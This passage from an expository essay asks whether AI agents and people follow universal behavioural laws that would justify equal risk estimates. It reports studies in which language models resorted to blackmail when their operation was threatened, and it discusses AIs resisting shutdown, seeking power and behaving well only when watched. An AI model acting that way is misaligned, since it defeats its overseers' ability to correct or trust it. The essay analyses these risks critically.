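People and AI agents also followed different rules when choosing whether to cooperate. A person's chance of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the number of neighbors who had cooperated in the previous round, with one line for people who had just cooperated and another for people who had just defected. On the grid, the probabilities for AI agents that had just cooperated differed from those for people by an average of 39 percentage points. For agents that had just defected, the slope had the opposite sign from the human one.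 When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random, the differences on the grid shrank but didn't disappear.

Two groups can have the same average rate of cooperation but respond differently to the same change, so the average alone is not enough to predict the response. In one imaginary group, everyone cooperates 30% of the time, whatever their neighbors do. In another, each member cooperates with a probability of 15% plus half the share of neighbors who cooperated. This group also settles at 30%, since 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. If players who always cooperate replace a fifth of each group, the remaining members of the first group still cooperate 30% of the time, but those of the second rise to about 42%.

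El and colleagues found a similar gap in groups made up only of AI agents. Their fitted rule reproduced the mix of group outcomes to within about five percentage points on average, but it overestimated how many agents kept changing their minds.

### How much does a common curve prove?

The curve in the majority-following model is the logistic function, which statisticians often use to model yes-or-no choices. Economists obtain the same curve by assuming that people compare two options with a certain kind of random error. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, the rescaled curve differs from the logistic one by less than one percentage point. A probability estimated from 200 replies has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so researchers can't easily use a single measured curve to distinguish between these explanations.

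Fitting β and h separately for every model and opinion pair also makes it easier for the curves to coincide. With nine models and 100 pairs, there are up to 1,800 fitted constants. The formula that puts all the magnets of one class on a single curve also gives each material its own constants, so this alone isn't a fatal objection. But magnets in one class also share fixed exponents. The Curie–Weiss model has one too, the one half in √(3(β − 1)). However, if everyone sees the whole group, almost any smooth S-shaped curve that treats the two opinions alike gives one half. Finding this exponent in both human and AI groups would therefore reveal little about how their members decide.

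The common curve is somewhat informative because agents can fail to follow it. GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went against small majorities, and the formula did not fit Llama 3 70B's curves for two of five prompts. Where the curve holds, two measured constants are enough to estimate when a group of identical agents will tip. An engineer could use that estimate without knowing why the curve has its shape.

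People differ, and averaging over their differences can give the wrong result. Suppose half the members of a group have a β of 3 and the other half have a β of zero. The average is 1.5, but the group settles at m ≈ 0.43, or 71% support for one opinion, whereas a group in which everyone has a β of 1.5 settles at 93%. Experiments on copies of one language model with the same prompt leave out such differences, which could change the outcome in a human group.

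None of these studies measured β and h in people. Researchers could give people the same lists of opinions, fit the constants for each person, and use them to predict how many committed supporters would tip a new group of those people. An accurate prediction would be better evidence of a shared law than another S-shaped curve. But the evidence would apply only to people who choose from a list, without the arguments, memories and personal ties of most human groups.

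## Could universality justify treating AI and biological agents as equivalent for risk?

Even if people and AI agents followed the same curve when choosing between two opinions, a bank couldn't use that curve to decide whether to trust an AI agent with its customers' money. The bank would want to know how often such an agent takes money without permission. It already has a long record of how often its clerks do this. If clerks and AI agents are alike in the way water and a magnet are alike, perhaps that record applies to both.

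### The argument in three premises

Let q be the chance, per opportunity, that an agent takes something valuable that it isn't allowed to take. This makes sense for a clerk with a cash drawer, a dog near an unguarded steak and a program with access to bank accounts. An argument for equal risk could go as follows:

1. Over a stated range of conditions, q depends on only a few parameters, such as the size of the gain, the chance of getting caught and the weight the agent gives to other people's interests.
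2. Substrate (neurons or chips) and origin (evolution or training) are not among these parameters.
3. The AI agents and the biological agents have the same values of the parameters.

It follows that q is the same for both.

The argument is more convincing if its conclusion is narrower. It could be limited to q, to sums below $10,000 under ordinary supervision, and to agreement within a factor of two. The second premise also allows chips and neurons to affect how much an agent cares about other people, as long as they have no further effect on q once that level of care is fixed. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, and the velocities of helium atoms are related to the pressure of the gas in the same way.

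Even in physics, universality wouldn't supply the third premise. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponent but different critical temperatures, and how large a temptation must be before an agent gives in seems more like a critical temperature. If clerks and AI agents followed the same law with different constants, the bank would still have to measure the constants for its AI agent.

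Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, comes close to claiming equivalence. He models any general intelligence on animals, including humans, and concludes that people should expect no better conduct from such an AI than from "well-behaved humans and trained animals". He argues partly that an agent needs its own drives, starting with self-preservation, to succeed in a complex and changing world. But he defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, so part of the similarity follows from his definition. He also expects such an AI to out-think humans and perhaps keep learning for far longer than a human lifetime. His conclusion is therefore better read as an upper limit on trust than as an estimate of q.

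*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) offers something closer to a short list of parameters. It describes agents by seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robot vacuum cleaner both have some of these capacities to a low degree. The list leaves out substrate, as the second premise requires. But the seven capacities probably don't determine q, because a guard and a burglar can have all of them to the same degree.

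To support the first premise, researchers would have to hold the listed parameters fixed, change everything else they can, and find that q stays the same. They can run this test on AI agents thousands of times. The experiments on opinions are discouraging, since rewording a prompt was enough to change the fitted constants. Researchers would also need a way to measure an agent's concern for others that doesn't rely on q. If "concern" just means whatever keeps an agent from stealing, the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

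The second premise is harder to test, because nobody can turn a clerk into a program by small steps. Researchers can vary the design and training of AI agents, which might show that q is insensitive to the differences among AIs. Extending that result to people would take either a theory that covers both people and AIs or a direct comparison at equal values of the parameters. In the nearest existing comparison, an experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, people and AI agents played the same game for the same payoffs but followed different rules, which is evidence against the premise. Testing the third premise would require measuring the parameters in both clerks and AI agents before looking at the thefts.

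Nobody seems to have done this experiment for q or anything like it. But three well-developed arguments about AI leave out substrate by design, and one of them might establish the second premise without such an experiment.

### Selection in silicon

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defends leaving out detail. People predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity and worked out the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. Hendrycks thinks we can similarly predict some traits of future AIs without knowing how engineers will build them. He predicts that the most influential AIs will be selfish, meaning they will pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

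Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more copies than others, and that copies resemble their originals. If two variants start in equal numbers and one leaves 10% more copies per generation, it will outnumber the other by 117 to 1 after 50 generations. The arithmetic is the same for bacteria and computer programs. Hendrycks expects companies to keep whichever AIs perform best. An AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will generally do better, and rival companies will copy it.

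Boudry, a philosopher who criticizes this argument, agrees that selection works "in silico just as well as in carbon" (*Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026). He objects that the three conditions for selection are minimal, and that populations that meet them can evolve in very different ways. *The Selfish Machine?*, which he wrote with Friederich, sets out this objection at length.

Copying is one example. When cells like ours copy DNA, they make at most about one error in ten billion letters, and those errors provide much of the variation that selection acts on. Boudry and Friederich ask where the variation among AIs will come from. If it comes from engineers, it can arrive in large, planned steps. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so a useful feature can spread between lineages instead of passing only from parent to offspring. They argue that the most important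 difference is that people direct the process. Farmers have long selected animals for docility, so the animals that survive that competition are tame.

In the arithmetic above, the 10% advantage is an input. It could belong to a ruthless variant or a docile one, depending on who or what selects between them. Hendrycks shows that substrate doesn't matter once we know which traits succeed, but he needs a separate argument that selfishness will be among them, and for that he relies on competition between companies. Boudry and Friederich reply that a ruthless market is not the same as blind selection, and compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. For example, an airline whose planes crash loses customers. The comparison is reasonable for faults that customers can see. But breeders can select only on what they observe, so an AI that behaves well only when watched would pass.

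The two sides disagree less about a world in which people no longer control how AIs are copied. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced on their own and competed without supervision. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. If control over reproduction matters this much, so does an agent's origin, and the second premise of the equivalence argument is wrong on that point.

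### Resources under most goals

An AI might also seek resources without any history of selection. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model consists of a set of states, each with a reward, and an agent that always takes the best route through them.

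Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. In 90% of the ways to assign ten different rewards to these ten states, the largest reward is in one of the nine, so the best policy is to stay on. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attributes this tendency to avoid shutdown to symmetries among the agent's possible routes and not to any human-like motive.

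The calculation doesn't depend on whether an agent runs on neurons or chips, so it is as substrate-neutral as the central limit theorem. But it averages over goals, and goals distinguish the guard from the burglar. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because he could commit many other crimes against her, most ways of shuffling his values would favor one of them, but that doesn't make his harmlessness a matter of luck. Neither his upbringing nor an AI's training assigns values at random.

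Thorstad also adds "Dreamland" to the example, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If we add 90 such states to the ten above and shuffle the rewards again, the best state is in Dreamland 90% of the time. By the original reasoning, most agents would want to count sheep forever. Objecting that a sensible agent would find all those states about equally dull requires knowing something about its goals. The percentages depend on how finely we divide the world into states, whereas critical exponents don't depend on the choice of coarse-graining in this way.

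Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In terms of q, money is as useful to him as to a thief. He cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

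Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. He considers an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so that every outcome is equally likely to be its favorite. If one choice gives the agent every option that another does and some more, it is more likely to take the first. But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict what such an agent will do in those cases.

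Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome always succeeds with the first choice, and succeeds 92% of the time with the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets it 11% of the time with the first choice and 25% with the second. If a measure of power is meant to predict behavior, we can't say which choice gives more power until we know which kind of goal is more common.

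The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-total control. Tarsney argues that such control would be attractive to an agent with almost any goals, unless it already expects to do very well without control or would have to give up a lot to get it. This result doesn't depend on the agent's substrate, so it would apply to a person too. But few people get the opportunity, and Tarsney expects the result to be much less informative about AIs that have many rivals of similar strength. The result therefore gives no reason to think that a clerk and an AI agent with access to the same accounts have the same q.

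### Two classes of "entropy collapse"

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, claim universality in so many words. Entropy here measures how evenly a system spreads its choices over N options, and it collapses when nearly all the choices fall on a few of them. If P(s) is the share of option s, their main rule for the next share is

P′(s) = (1 − w) P(s)^g / Σ P(r)^g + w/N

where the sum runs over all options r. The exponent g is the strength of feedback. With g = 2 and w = 0, shares of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. The number w is the fraction of fresh variety, spread evenly over all the options. An even spread is stable as long as g is below 1/(1 − w), which is 1.05 if w is 5%.

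According to Truong and Truong, systems with feedback fall into two universality classes. In one, the feedback curves upward, as P^g does when g is above 1, and diversity collapses suddenly and is hard to restore. In the other, the feedback is linear, and the loss of diversity is gradual and reversible. They apply the theory to AI models that learn from their own output, to genes in a population and to economic institutions. They call the AI case exact, the biological case approximate and the economic case qualitative.

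The evidence for universality is weaker than it looks. The comparison covers five rules, but three of these are the formula above with g multiplied by 0.5, 1 or 2. Dividing g by each rule's own threshold therefore has to make these three curves coincide, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers agree after conversion. For one of the linear rules, the reported exponent is 0.51 in one place and 0.12 in another.

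The biological case has a more serious problem. To get from natural selection to their formula, Truong and Truong replace P(1 + s log P) with P(1 + s), where s is now the advantage of a fitter gene. But log P is never positive, so the correction has the wrong sign. Suppose 10% of a population carries a gene with a 5% advantage. Selection raises its share to 10.4% in the next generation. The formula with g = 1.05 lowers it to 9.1%, because it increases the share of whatever is already common.

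The AI case is exact only if the model learns the distribution of its own output perfectly and receives outside data in which every word is equally common, unlike human text. The constants for economies were chosen to match an economist's historical rankings, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has measured them independently. So the paper shows at most that some details don't matter within one family of formulas. It doesn't show that organisms or institutions follow those formulas, and loss of diversity is a different quantity from q.

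### Differences that might matter

None of these arguments shows that the differences between AI and biological agents are irrelevant to q. At least four differences seem likely to matter.

One is training. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) discusses simulations in which language models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. It attributes this behavior to the training text, which is full of threats, ultimatums and forced bargains as well as everyday kindness. Some of the models acknowledged the ethical rules they were breaking, which is a reason not to rely on Thorstad's own test, in which GPT-4o said it would refuse to give people tumors to speed up cancer research.

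If they are right, these models resemble people because they learned from people. That is a shared cause, like the one behind the sex ratios of deer and beetles, and it doesn't imply that the details of each system are irrelevant. We should expect the resemblance to weaken in systems that learn from something else. Chai and Railton mention AlphaZero, which became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself and made moves no human had taught it. One could test the explanation by training two models that are identical except that one's training text leaves out the coercive material, then comparing how they behave under pressure.

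Exact copying can change the risk from a group even if q is the same for each member. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest. On average ten are dishonest, and the chance of more than 100 is negligible. Suppose instead that a bank uses 1,000 copies of one AI model, with a 1% chance that a flaw in the model makes every copy dishonest. The average is still ten, but in one case out of a hundred all 1,000 are dishonest at once. Copies with different prompts won't always act alike, so real groups would fall somewhere in between.

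This also affects safeguards that banks designed for people. If two clerks must approve each payment, and each independently misses 10% of the bad ones, only 1% get past both. Two copies of an AI model could miss the same bad payments and let through the full 10%.

Rescaling time, as physicists rescale temperature, doesn't make a fast agent equivalent to a slow one, because the supervisor doesn't speed up with the agent. If the supervisor takes an hour to notice a theft, a clerk may have had ten more chances to steal by then, and a program 10,000. Hendrycks makes a similar point about evolution, since many generations of AIs could pass in minutes. Sornette and his coauthors worry that speed removes the delays in which institutions have corrected their mistakes.

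AI agents also depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, whereas a rat finds its own food. This probably lowers some risks today, because people can cut off the power. That protection may not last. Hendrycks expects some AIs to become so entangled with power grids and financial systems that switching them off would be very disruptive. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, Müller and his coauthors recommend that humans keep complete and centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would preserve a difference between AI systems and wild animals that the equivalence argument treats as unimportant.

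### Rare events

Even a correct claim of universality might not cover the events that matter most for risk. The central limit theorem is a good example because we can calculate everything. The average of 100 independent quantities, each with a variance of 1, has a standard deviation of 0.1 and nearly follows a bell curve.

The table compares quantities that themselves follow a bell curve with the radioactive waiting times from the ten-step example, which follow an exponential distribution centered on zero.

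| Average exceeds its mean by | Chance with bell-curve terms | Chance with exponential terms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.13% | 0.28% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 7 million | about 150 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 9 billion billion | 1 in 4 trillion | about 2.4 million |

For ordinary deviations of the average from its mean, it makes almost no difference whether the terms follow a bell curve or an exponential distribution. For large deviations, the difference is enormous. With 100 terms, an average that exceeds the mean by 0.9 is about 2.4 million times as likely if the terms are exponential, and with 200 terms the ratio rises to nearly 6 trillion. The ratio grows because the chance of exceeding the mean by a fixed amount x falls roughly as e^(−nI), where n is the number of terms and I is x²/2 for the bell curve and x − ln(1 + x) for the exponential. At x = 0.9,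 these are 0.405 and 0.258. The third and higher cumulants, which are irrelevant for typical values of the average, control the chance of extreme ones.

Some disasters don't result from averaging many independent contributions. A single decision can cause one, and Amir's limit laws for extremes may describe others. But those laws also depend on the tail of the original distribution, where people have the fewest observations.

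Clerks and AI agents could therefore have the same average losses and the same month-to-month variation in everyday work, yet differ greatly in how often they cause a ruinous loss. Testing can't easily reveal this difference. If a bank gives an AI agent 1,000 chances to steal and it takes none of them, the bank can be 95% confident only that q is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 thefts over a million opportunities. Testers would also have to include unusual conditions, since the crab circuits that looked identical in mild water failed at different temperatures.

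### When a mechanism is missing

An AI's lack of a biological mechanism doesn't rule out the behavior that mechanism produces in animals. This is a weaker claim that doesn't require universality. Boudry and Friederich describe an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that, at least in its simplest form, conflicts with this claim. Zador and LeCun argue that humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection shaped them, and that since AIs are not products of natural selection, there is no reason to expect such drives in them.

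A single alternative route to the behavior blocks the inference. An AI might resist shutdown because staying on helps with its assigned task, or because it learned from human text how people respond to threats. It might also belong to a line of AIs that spread because they were hard to switch off. None of these routes requires fear, hormones or a body. The claim requires only multiple realizability, so it holds even if the routes are fragile and have nothing else in common.

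But it establishes only a possibility. Airplanes show that flight doesn't require feathers, but nobody would estimate an airline's accident rate from the accidents of birds. Similarly, the bank's records on its clerks can suggest which kinds of theft to look for, since an AI agent that learned from human text may know the same tricks, but the bank still has to find out how often the agent uses them.

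An AI's lack of a history of natural selection can still be evidence that it has no drive to survive. If natural selection were the only known source of that drive, an AI without that history would probably lack it. With several other possible sources, the lack of that history is weaker evidence, and someone would have to examine the AI's goals, its training data and the people or programs that decide which versions get copied.
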